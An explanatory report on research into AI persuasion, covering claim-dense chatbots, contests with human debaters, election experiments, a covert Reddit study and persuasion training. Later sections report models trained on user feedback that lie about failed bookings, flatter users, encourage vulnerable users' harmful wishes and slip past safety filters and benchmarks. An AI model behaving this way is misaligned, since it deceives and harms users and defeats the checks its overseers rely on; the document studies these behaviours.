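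The information prompt had an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. The next best prompt beat the basic prompt by only 1.4 points, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than no strategy. This counts against theories that people resist facts that threaten their political identity and respond better to appeals to their group or values. It does not show that the other strategies are weak in themselves, because human canvassers have changed attitudes durably through long personal conversations, and people may find the same approach less convincing from a machine that they do not believe can empathise.

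Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the pattern to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from about 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.87, where the maximum is 1). The researchers then compared average claim counts and average opinions afterwards across the sets of instructions, and found that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

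The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the relationship could be anywhere from almost absent to nearly perfect. The researchers also randomly assigned the chatbot's instructions, not the number of claims it made. An instruction to cite evidence might also make a chatbot write more, sound more expert or keep to the point, and any of these could explain the persuasion.

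In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a better test by limiting the length and speed of some chatbots' replies. The unrestricted chatbots averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second. The restricted ones averaged 55 words and waited about 92 seconds, close to the pace of the champion debaters in the same study. The restricted chatbots made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted ones, and their persuasive effect was 4.2 points smaller.

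At 0.30 points per claim, losing 25 claims should have reduced persuasion by about 7.5 points. The actual drop was smaller, which suggests that each additional claim adds less than the one before. Hackenburg and colleagues now model persuasion against the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds the same amount. If the missing claims explain the whole drop, doubling the number of claims adds about 2.6 points, whether from 5 to 10 or from 20 to 40.

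The restriction changed length and speed as well as the number of claims, so it does not isolate the effect of claims either. Other results from the same experiments suggest that claims are the most likely cause. Participants who talked to a restricted chatbot rated its arguments, and how much they had learned, about 12 points lower. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points. When the researchers analysed claims and words together, claims were more closely linked to persuasion. Human persuaders who made more claims also tended to do better, so the mechanism is probably not unique to machines. Akbulut and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues found that chatbots in the United States, Canada and Poland also persuaded voters with facts and evidence.

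Why a larger number of claims should work is less clear. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possibilities:

- Each claim adds a little to the case.
- More claims make it likelier that one of them will be the argument this person finds convincing.
- People take the sheer number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

Whether this counts as manipulation depends partly on which possibility is correct. A resident who weighs each fact about the flood defences is reasoning, but one who gives in because the facts keep coming is doing little reasoning. The second possibility would also help explain why personalisation adds so little, since picking the right claim for each person in advance matters less when a chatbot makes 25 of them.

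Hackenburg and colleagues raise the related worry that long, rapid messages leave people little time to think of objections. Opinions formed with little thought usually fade faster, yet the chatbots' effect lasted at least as well as that of slower human persuaders. This is some evidence against the worry, but it is too indirect to dismiss it.

Newer models may make even more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment that gave a more recent model a persuasion prompt and 60 of the issues from the 2025 study. The chatbot made 2.01 claims per message, about 2.9 times the earlier average of 0.70. Part of the increase may be unrelated to progress in AI, because the experiment did not compare models under controlled conditions and the earlier average includes small models and chatbots instructed to tell stories or listen.

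### What happens to accuracy

The count of claims includes false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100, and counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. By that standard, 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate. The ratings correlated well with those of the professional fact-checkers (0.84), but the fact-checkers saw only messages by the older GPT-4o, so this is weaker evidence that the ratings are reliable for the other models' claims.

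Accuracy was lowest where persuasion was strongest. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had instructions to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, against 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5 the same instruction cut accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Other changes to the models had these effects:

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
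|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of the older version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model selects the replies of Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Largest Llama model told to use invented information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that false claims do not in themselves make a model more persuasive. The model instructed to invent information made more false claims than the same model with the ordinary information prompt, but was no more persuasive. The number of false claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A plausible explanation is that a model prompted to keep producing evidence runs out of true claims it can recall and fills the gap with false ones. If so, false claims are a by-product of the demand for quantity,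 and a model that could check its facts as it wrote might be just as persuasive without them. In 2026, accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

To estimate what someone determined to persuade could achieve, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations from the 2025 experiments with the highest predicted persuasiveness, based on the combination of language model, instructions, training and personalisation. In those conversations the effect was 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. The chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation in the study.

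People seem to be bad at noticing false claims in these conversations. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also linked as closely as true ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The resident may therefore feel better informed after a conversation about the flood tax even if several of the claims that changed her mind were false.

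## Do AI systems persuade better than people, and do they change votes and actions?

A campaign that doesn't use a chatbot will usually rely on people, rather than on the social media software with which Bengio compared AI systems. Chatbots that only match those people make persuasion cheaper, but if chatbots beat the most skilled of them, whoever has the best chatbot could win arguments that used to depend on having the better speaker or the better case.

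### The earlier comparisons

Until recently, researchers usually found little difference between AI and people in how well they persuade. Huang and Wang pooled 121 experiments on early AI systems, with 53,977 participants. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that they found AI influenced attitudes and behaviour about as much as people did but was worse at changing what people intended to do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pools only direct comparisons between messages by language models and messages by people. The models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive, which is too small to distinguish from no difference (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). On a 100-point opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that is half a point.

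Many of the human writers in this research were online workers with little reason to try hard. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, used professional political consultants instead. They showed 4,955 Americans messages by the consultants or by GPT-4 on vaccine mandates, deportations and whether US elections are rigged. GPT-4's messages moved opinion 2 to 3 points further on average, but the whole advantage came from right-leaning messages. GPT-4 beat the consultants by about 6 points when arguing against vaccine mandates, and had no significant lead when arguing for them. The consultants may have written weaker messages for the right-leaning side, in which case GPT-4's lead reflects their weaker writing as much as its own persuasiveness.

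In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave participants a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question and paid them more for correct answers. A partner, either another participant or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer. Human partners earned more when they succeeded. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

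When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human partner did. Claude's lead was small for true answers (88.6% against 85.1%) and larger for false ones (45.7% against 35.4%). These percentages include people who would have chosen the same answer anyway, so only the differences measure Claude's advantage. Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human partners did not. Liu and colleagues think people complied less once they had seen that the AI was unreliable.

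### Chatbots against champion debaters

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared chatbots with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments designed to give the humans the best possible chance. The chatbots and human persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three experiments concerned ten British policy positions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot, a human persuader or a neutral chat, and didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person. They instructed the chatbots, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, to supply information, the strategy that had worked best in 2025.

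The weakest human group was ordinary online workers. A second group was roughly the best tenth of 1,154 such workers, selected through a knockout tournament. The researchers also hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten positions, picking those they expected to argue best. The best performers in every group except the ordinary workers could win up to £1,000.

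| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Positions sent a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with the chatbot as a training partner | 9.7 |

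In the same analysis, the chatbots' effect was about 12.9 points, which was 4.6 points larger than the debaters' effect before coaching and 8.2 points larger than the ordinary workers'. Among people who opposed a position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to a chatbot, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the human group.

A few gifted individuals might still have persuaded better than the chatbots without affecting their group's average, so the researchers estimated an effect for every human persuader. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points. Their method pulls individual estimates towards the group's average, which could hide a rare talent. But when they estimated each person separately, only 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the chatbots' average, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance.

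### Why experts could tie with a slower chatbot

In two four-hour coaching sessions, the debaters could argue with the chatbot, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view. They could also see what the chatbot would have written in their place at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5).

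Some of the chatbots in the second experiment had to write short messages at a human pace, which reduced their persuasive effect by 4.2 points. The coached debaters were about as persuasive as these restricted chatbots, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). Even if coaching taught debaters that more evidence persuades, they still could not type as fast as an unrestricted chatbot, whose replies were about five times as long as theirs.

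The number of claims does not fully explain the tie. Coaching added about 1.6 checkable claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which took the debaters from roughly 3 claims to between 4 and 5. The restricted chatbots made about 12, so they should still have won if only the number of claims mattered. The debaters' claims were apparently more persuasive on average. In one of the researchers' statistical models, which held the number of claims equal, people came out 1.4 points ahead, although the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes no difference. Human skill seems to matter, but an unrestricted chatbot can outweigh it by making many more claims.

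Liu and colleagues instead attributed Claude's success in their quiz to the greater conviction its language expressed. That explanation does not fit the 2026 results, in which the chatbots used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and accounting for such words did not reduce the chatbots' lead.

This also helps explain why the older comparisons found so little advantage for AI. Many of them tested single messages, which give a model little chance to benefit from its speed, while the 2026 chatbots could write as much as they liked over up to ten turns. Better models probably matter too, because even the restricted chatbots matched coached champions, whereas the models in the older research only matched much less practised writers. Researchers also knew by 2026 which instructions worked.

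The chatbots' lead over human persuaders shrank with time. At the follow-up five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect was 1.9 points, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### From opinions to donations and petitions

People can change an opinion without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, a professional canvasser or a chatbot that discussed a neutral subject, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm, AppcoUK, had raised more than £824,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

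Compared with the neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The gap of 14.7 pence is better established (11.3 to 18.1). More people donated after talking to Claude, and those who donated gave more. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much participants gave.

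Claude's success may be partly due to the researchers' instructions. They told it to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, a strategy that had already done well in a test of political action. The canvassers also had to type, though they normally work face to face.

That earlier test is Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). Chatbots tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to support one of eight causes, and participants could then donate to the organisation behind it or sign a real petition with their name and email address. The conversations had sizeable effects on what people did. Packing a conversation with information works well for changing opinions, but it was less effective at getting people to act. A test that measures only opinions could therefore miss a system that is good at prompting action.

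### Voters in three countries

Policy positions may be easier to shift than loyalty to a candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots arguing for one of the two leading candidates could change voters' preferences before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the United States, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. If the participant already supported the chatbot's candidate, it tried to strengthen that support and encourage them to vote.

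Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 to 100 between the two candidates and said how they would vote if the election were held that day. Each figure in the table is the difference between people who talked to opposing chatbots. The preference figure for Poland is not strictly comparable because it comes from a news report, The Star's *Studies* (2025), which describes shifts of up to 10 points among opposition supporters.

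| Election | Shift in preference (points) | Stated vote for the candidate on the left or centre (percentage points) | Stated vote for the candidate on the right (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 | Harris, 3.1 | Trump, 2.2 |
| Canada | 10.0 | Carney, 8.4 | Poilievre, 9.8 |
| Poland | Up to 10 | Trzaskowski, 9.5 | Nawrocki, 6.3 |

The 2.9-point difference between the two American chatbots combines their effects in opposite directions, so if they were equally effective, each moved preferences by about 1.4 points. The same caution applies to a statement by David Rand, a senior member of the team, who told reporters that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland had switched their vote. In Canada, the share intending to vote for Carney rose by 5.0 percentage points after conversations with the chatbot that supported him, and Poilievre's share rose by 7.2 points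 after conversations with his. Both changes are large for one conversation, but smaller than one in ten.

The effects seem to be largest where opinions are least settled. Few people were undecided about Trump, but the same researchers also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, which most voters had probably thought about much less. Strong opponents who talked to a chatbot were 14.8 points more favourable afterwards than a control group. Among people without extreme views, those who heard the case for legalisation were 22.7 points more favourable than those who heard the case against. These groups had only 99 and 193 members, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both effects are far larger than any the researchers found for Harris or Trump.

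The chatbots had less effect on whether supporters intended to vote. American participants who talked to their own candidate's chatbot became about 2 points more likely to say they would vote than those who talked to the opponent's chatbot. Most of the change came from people who had not already been certain they would vote. The chatbots had no significant overall effect on turnout intentions in Canada, and in Poland they had an effect only among Trzaskowski's supporters.

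Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the research, that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning candidates, in every country and with every model. The researchers had told the chatbots to stick to facts, so a campaign could spread falsehoods without intending to, and one side's voters could receive more of them than the other's.

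### How this compares with ordinary campaigning

Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. According to an article by Science in Poland, the American chatbots' effects on voters who initially preferred the other candidate, the group that moved most, were about four times those of advertising in 2016 and 2020. Among everyone who talked to a given chatbot, intended votes rose by 2.1 percentage points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. These increases still exceed the estimate for advertising, but by much less.

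In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot was about as persuasive as a short campaign video. They randomly assigned participants to talk to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, watch a video of 30 to 60 seconds, or do neither, and tested three political issues. The model was older than those of 2026 and the issues were different, so the result does not refute the comparison with debaters. But this experiment compared both methods directly, while the fourfold ratio relies on separate studies with different participants and questions. The video also took a minute or less to watch and required no reply.

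Canvassing is a tougher test of AI persuasion than advertising. Hackenburg and colleagues cite field experiments in which long doorstep conversations had lasting effects on attitudes, for example by reducing prejudice against transgender people. In their own study, canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, but they did so by text message, with strangers who had agreed to take part. It is unknown how a chatbot would compare with the same canvassers talking to people on their doorsteps.

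### Objections and replies

Participants in all these experiments had agreed to read and reply. One referee objected in the published peer reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments, and that distraction and cynicism would reduce the effect in a real campaign. This is a strong objection to the absolute figures but a weaker one to the comparison between chatbots and people, because both faced the same willing audience. The chatbots' lead also held in participants' first sessions and in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined.

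The restriction to text probably matters more for that comparison. Typing slows people down, and the experiments also prevented them from pasting in prepared material or composing a reply while they waited. People talk much faster than they type, and a chatbot cannot deliver 300 words in a second to a listener. If volume explains the chatbots' lead, the lead should shrink in spoken conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that other large studies found only a small benefit from video over text in political messages. Those studies did not compare people with chatbots, though, so they cannot show whether the lead would shrink. The chatbot experiments also did not include friends, doctors or anyone else the participant already trusted.

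The experiments also leave out opponents, who in a real campaign would argue the other side or at least attack the chatbot itself. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics, and people who perceived it as politically biased were harder to persuade. A rival party could try to create that impression. The resident who has just heard 25 claims for the flood-defence tax may also hear 25 against it from a neighbour or another chatbot. Lin and colleagues tested chatbots for both sides, but each participant heard from only one.

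One referee asked how many people had actually changed sides. The figures on intended votes answer this only partly, because people do not always vote as they say they will. Signing a petition and donating part of a £1 bonus are real actions, but they are smaller steps than abandoning a party. No experiment described here measured how participants actually voted, so finding out whether chatbots have changed votes in real elections requires different evidence.

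### The secret test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid these artificial conditions by testing chatbots on people who did not know about the experiment. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over about four months, AI accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changed their view, and the AI accounts received 137, or about one for every 13 comments.

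According to a draft of the findings, reported by iAfrica in 2025, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The researchers also wrote that users never said they suspected an AI had written the comments.

Nobody in the forum had consented, and its moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended. The researchers falsely told the models that users had agreed to take part. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* revealed that the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university later said the results would not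 be published, and Reddit's top lawyer said the company was considering legal action, 404 Media reported.

The claim of a three- to sixfold advantage therefore rests on an unpublished draft, and the study's design gives further reasons to doubt it. Human commenters choose which posts to answer and how much effort to make, so their success rate is a poor baseline. A delta records what someone chose to say in public on one day, in a forum whose members come to have their opinions challenged. The invented identities are a bigger problem, because a user who gave a delta to a supposed assault survivor may have been responding to an experience that never happened, so the result at least partly measures deception. The deltas do show that some people will publicly credit an AI account with changing their view without being paid to read its comments.

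## Can a system learn from people how to influence them?

Bengio suspected that AI systems might learn from their interactions with people how best to influence emotions and beliefs. A chatbot could also become persuasive in ways that don't involve learning from the people it talks to. It could imitate persuasive writing in its training text, or its developer could deliberately train it to change minds. It could also learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it, if manipulation led to the approval or engagement that its training rewards.

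### Imitating successful persuaders

A system can learn to write persuasively by imitation, without being rewarded for persuading anyone. Carroll and colleagues point out that examining a system's objective is not enough to find such behaviour, because it comes from the training data. But text on the internet seldom comes with a record of how it affected readers. A model trained on thousands of campaign letters can write a typical one without any information about which letters won votes.

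In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues selected about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations and trained two Llama models to reproduce them. Any resulting gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. The selection method may be part of the reason. Some participants change their answers a lot whatever the chatbot writes, so the most successful conversations will include some in which the chatbot was not unusually persuasive.

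Dalmiere and colleagues had more success with imitation. They began with a small Llama model that rarely refused requests, and trained it on conspiracy websites until it stopped declining to write persuasive text. They then trained it on a published collection of arguments. After this, its texts changed readers' opinions by 0.30 standard deviations more than texts from the model trained only on conspiracy websites. Finally, they trained it on pairs of arguments for the same claim to prefer the one that had changed readers' opinions more. This added 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

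The two results on imitation can be reconciled by the models' different starting abilities. Good examples can greatly improve a model that writes like a conspiracy website, but the Llama models in the 2025 experiments had less room to improve because they could already hold a persuasive conversation.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

In the same experiments, the reward model that picked replies was a version of GPT-4o. Participants had stated their opinions only before and after each conversation, so the model had to infer the effect of each reply from patterns across its 56,283 training conversations.

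Selecting replies with this model added 2.3 points to the effect of the open Llama models. The smaller Llama model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. For commercial models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which their developers had already post-trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.63 points over a baseline of 9.8.

Some arithmetic helps to explain the difference. Suppose that the possible replies at one point in a conversation differ in how far they would move the participant, and that these differences follow a normal distribution. A single reply, drawn at random, will be average. If the chatbot drafts 12, the best of them will on average lie 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. The software can't see which reply is really best, however, and has to rely on the reward model's predictions. The expected gain is therefore:

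gain per turn = 1.63 × ρ × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the replies' true effects, and ρ is the correlation between those effects and the predictions. If σ were 0.5 points and ρ were 0.4, each turn would gain about 0.33 points. Over seven turns, the average length of a conversation, the total gain would be 2.3 points if the gains added up. These values are invented to fit the result for the open models, and other pairs would fit equally well. If the replies were half as varied, the total gain would fall to about 1.1 points. If the reward model's predictions were no better than guesses, ρ would be zero and there would be no gain, however many replies the chatbot drafted.

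Each additional draft reply helps less than the one before. The best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 only 2.51. Hackenburg and colleagues used 12 candidates in their second experiment and 20 in their third. With the commercial models, selecting among candidates added nothing in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and 0.80 points in the third. That difference is far too large for eight extra candidates to explain. The two experiments also used different sets of models.

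The researchers suspect that the commercial models gained little because extensive post-training makes their replies more alike, which would reduce σ. But the reward model may instead have predicted less well for these models, and the size of the gain alone can't show which explanation is right. In each conversation, the reward model chose only among replies written under the same instructions, so it couldn't choose between, say, a story and a list of facts. The researchers think it could do better with fewer restrictions.

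Among the open models, using a reward model to select replies added about 1.15 checkable claims per conversation, although the researchers had not specified that such claims persuade people. This is direct evidence that software can learn from real people's reactions how to influence them. The researchers built the reward model for this purpose, and training it required tens of thousands of conversations with participants who answered questions about their beliefs.

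### Practising on simulated listeners

Selection requires a chatbot to write a dozen drafts for every reply it sends. Reinforcement learning could make its first draft persuasive, but the training takes a very large number of practice conversations. In 2026, two research teams used other language models as the audience for these conversations.

In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to persuade a larger one, which played a person with a hidden psychological profile. That person might resent pressure, for example, or regard the disputed belief as part of who they are. The conversations covered subjects such as healthcare, money and work.

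After each exchange, the software made a temporary copy of the conversation and put three yes-or-no questions to the listener in it:

- Has the persuader understood what worries me?
- Is the persuader persuasive?
- Am I more open to the proposal than before?

It read the listener's probabilities for "yes" and "no", subtracted one from the other, and averaged the three results to get a belief score B between −1 and 1. The persuader's reward for each turn was half the change in that score:

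reward = (B after − B before) ÷ 2

If B rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward was 0.2. Because the reward depended on the change in B rather than its level, the persuader got no reward for a listener who was receptive from the start. The persuader also received a larger reward at the end if the listener accepted the proposal, and a penalty if the listener refused.

The trained model won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the same model trained only on the outcomes of conversations and 25.8% for the best of five models without this training. Outright refusals were similarly rare for all of them, so the improvement came from conversations that would otherwise have ended without a clear yes or no. The trained model also did well with simulated listeners based on models that were not used in its training.

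Liu and colleagues did not ask their listeners whether the persuader's claims were true or whether they felt pressured, although they had designed some of the listeners to resist pressure. Their method also requires reading probabilities from inside the listener, which is possible with a language model but not with a person. A company that wanted to train a system on its users this way would have to ask them what they believe, or guess it from what they write.

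*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) describes a fundraising chatbot trained on simulated donors. After every exchange, the software estimated the donor's personality and chose among 27 strategies, such as praising the donor or appealing to the charity's credibility. It was rewarded according to whether the donor agreed to give, how much, and whether the donor later changed their mind. Using the personality estimates increased the rewards. But simulated donors can be unrealistic, and in the paper's sample conversation the donor takes on the fundraiser's role and asks whether two dollars "would feel comfortable". In the 2025 experiments, personalisation made little difference to real people's political opinions.

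### Manipulation that nobody asked for

All these researchers set out to make models persuasive. Companies have more ordinary reasons to train on their users' reactions, since ratings cost nothing to collect and satisfied users come back. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, investigated what such training could do. They took a small Llama model that its developer had trained to behave safely, let it talk to simulated users, and trained it on the equivalent of their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They then repeated the process with the updated model. The training did not reward manipulation as such.

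| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Apparent success, because users could not see that the booking tool had failed | To lie that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of it |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after the user went ahead | To leave out the risks |
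| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model learned these habits within a few rounds of training. In the political setting, it developed an extreme form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. This differs slightly from what Bengio described, because a model that agrees with someone may entrench a belief without creating a new one. The advice setting comes closer, since the model made users more likely to do something they had been unsure about. Williams and colleagues concede that the simulated feedback in this setting was unrealistic, because trying the harmful thing always led to a good experience.

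Not everyone rewards bad advice, so a further experiment in the therapy setting divided users into a vulnerable group, who approved of harmful encouragement, and a majority who did not. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the vulnerable users were not explicitly described as gullible.

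A simplified calculation shows why training would lead to this. Suppose that vulnerable users give encouragement a score of +1 and frank advice −1, and that everyone else does the opposite. With 2% of users in the vulnerable group, the average scores are:

- Frank advice for everyone: 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96
- Encouragement for everyone: 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96
- Encouragement for vulnerable users and frank advice for the rest: 0.98 + 0.02 = 1.00

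Targeting vulnerable users earns the highest score, but only 0.04 more than being frank with everyone, so a developer who watched the average rating would hardly notice the difference.

This also limits what we can infer from the small average benefit of personalisation. An average gain of 0.43 points could come from a gain of more than 20 points for one person in 50 and none for everyone else. There is no evidence that this happened in the 2025 experiments, but the average alone does not rule it out.

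The results fit Cardiff University's proposed condition for manipulation without intent, that the behaviour exists partly because it tends to have this kind of influence. Before training, the model's answers were almost all unobjectionable, except in some of the advice conversations. It began to mislead users once doing so earned approval.

### Why the safeguards had mixed results

Williams and colleagues first tried adding general safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful encouragement. This is probably because the model could learn from the examples how to behave in other conversations while still learning to encourage vulnerable users, whose approval continued to reward it.

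The added examples improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, which made it look safer than it was. Even without these examples, the tests often failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original, presumably because the tests contain few of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

A second safeguard used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it classified as harmful before the chatbot trained on them. This often helped more, but it backfired in the booking setting. The filter caught the lies about successful bookings, so the chatbot stopped telling them and learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This still avoided the bad rating that came with admitting an error,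 and the filter often missed it.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter was good at recognising harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to produce them by generalising from borderline conversations that the filter had let through. Under both safeguards, training still maximised users' approval, and the model learned to win it in ways the safeguards didn't block.

Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When Williams and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning before replying to vulnerable users, it usually justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. They caution that this reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so they do not treat it as proof of a plan to manipulate.

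The biggest weakness of this evidence is that every user was simulated. The researchers chose which replies the simulated users would like, so the experiments show what training does when some people reward manipulation, but not how many real people do. They found the same pattern in several Gemma models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, but all the models they trained are small and old by the standards of 2026. Training over longer conversations did not make the behaviour noticeably worse, though the researchers attribute this to unstable training.

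Experiments with real people offer some support. Wen and colleagues (2024), cited by Williams and colleagues, found that training on human feedback can lead a model to mislead the people judging its answers to factual and coding questions. Those judges were assessing answers rather than discussing their own lives, so the stakes were lower. Williams and colleagues argue that users should be easier to exploit than such judges, because a chatbot can pick up a good deal of information about a user but normally has none about a judge.

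### Competing for an audience

Competition could put similar pressure on a model, even if everyone involved wants honest messages. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to write product descriptions, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different life stories chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write the version that most of them preferred. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

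El and Zou summarize the election task as a 4.9% gain in vote share accompanied by 22.3% more disinformation, but these figures come from different models. The 4.9% gain comes from a Llama model, which won 54.9% of simulated choices against its untrained version and whose disinformation rose by 26.2%. A Qwen model trained by another method won 52.4%, and the share of its messages containing disinformation rose by 22.3%, from 5.7% to 7.0%, or about 13 more messages in every thousand.

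The rise in disinformation also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the life stories with basic facts such as age, education and income, the average change in disinformation across models and training methods was zero. Populist language increased with both audiences. In the social media task, false content rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts for one Qwen model but fell for both versions of the Llama model.

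Some of the false statements look more like errors than attempts to persuade. A model trained on feedback about news posts changed a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, which hardly makes the post more persuasive. Another model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product information did not mention the material. Specific details may make a message more appealing, and training that rewards them without checking their accuracy will encourage a model to invent some. This resembles the 2025 persuasion experiments, in which chatbots that supplied more information were also less accurate.

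The audiences in this training were also simulated, and they had no way to look anything up. El and Zou acknowledge that real people could draw on outside knowledge and penalize made-up claims. El and Zou ran one test with real people, who chose between product descriptions written by the Llama model before and after training. In 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), people said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy the product, almost the same advantage as in the simulation. A skill learned from simulated customers can carry over to real ones, at least in a hypothetical purchase, but El and Zou did not test election messages this way.

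### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT provided evidence from outside the laboratory. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered the chatbot. Users soon complained that the updated model flattered them. OpenAI later wrote that it had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company withdrew the update, as Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reported.

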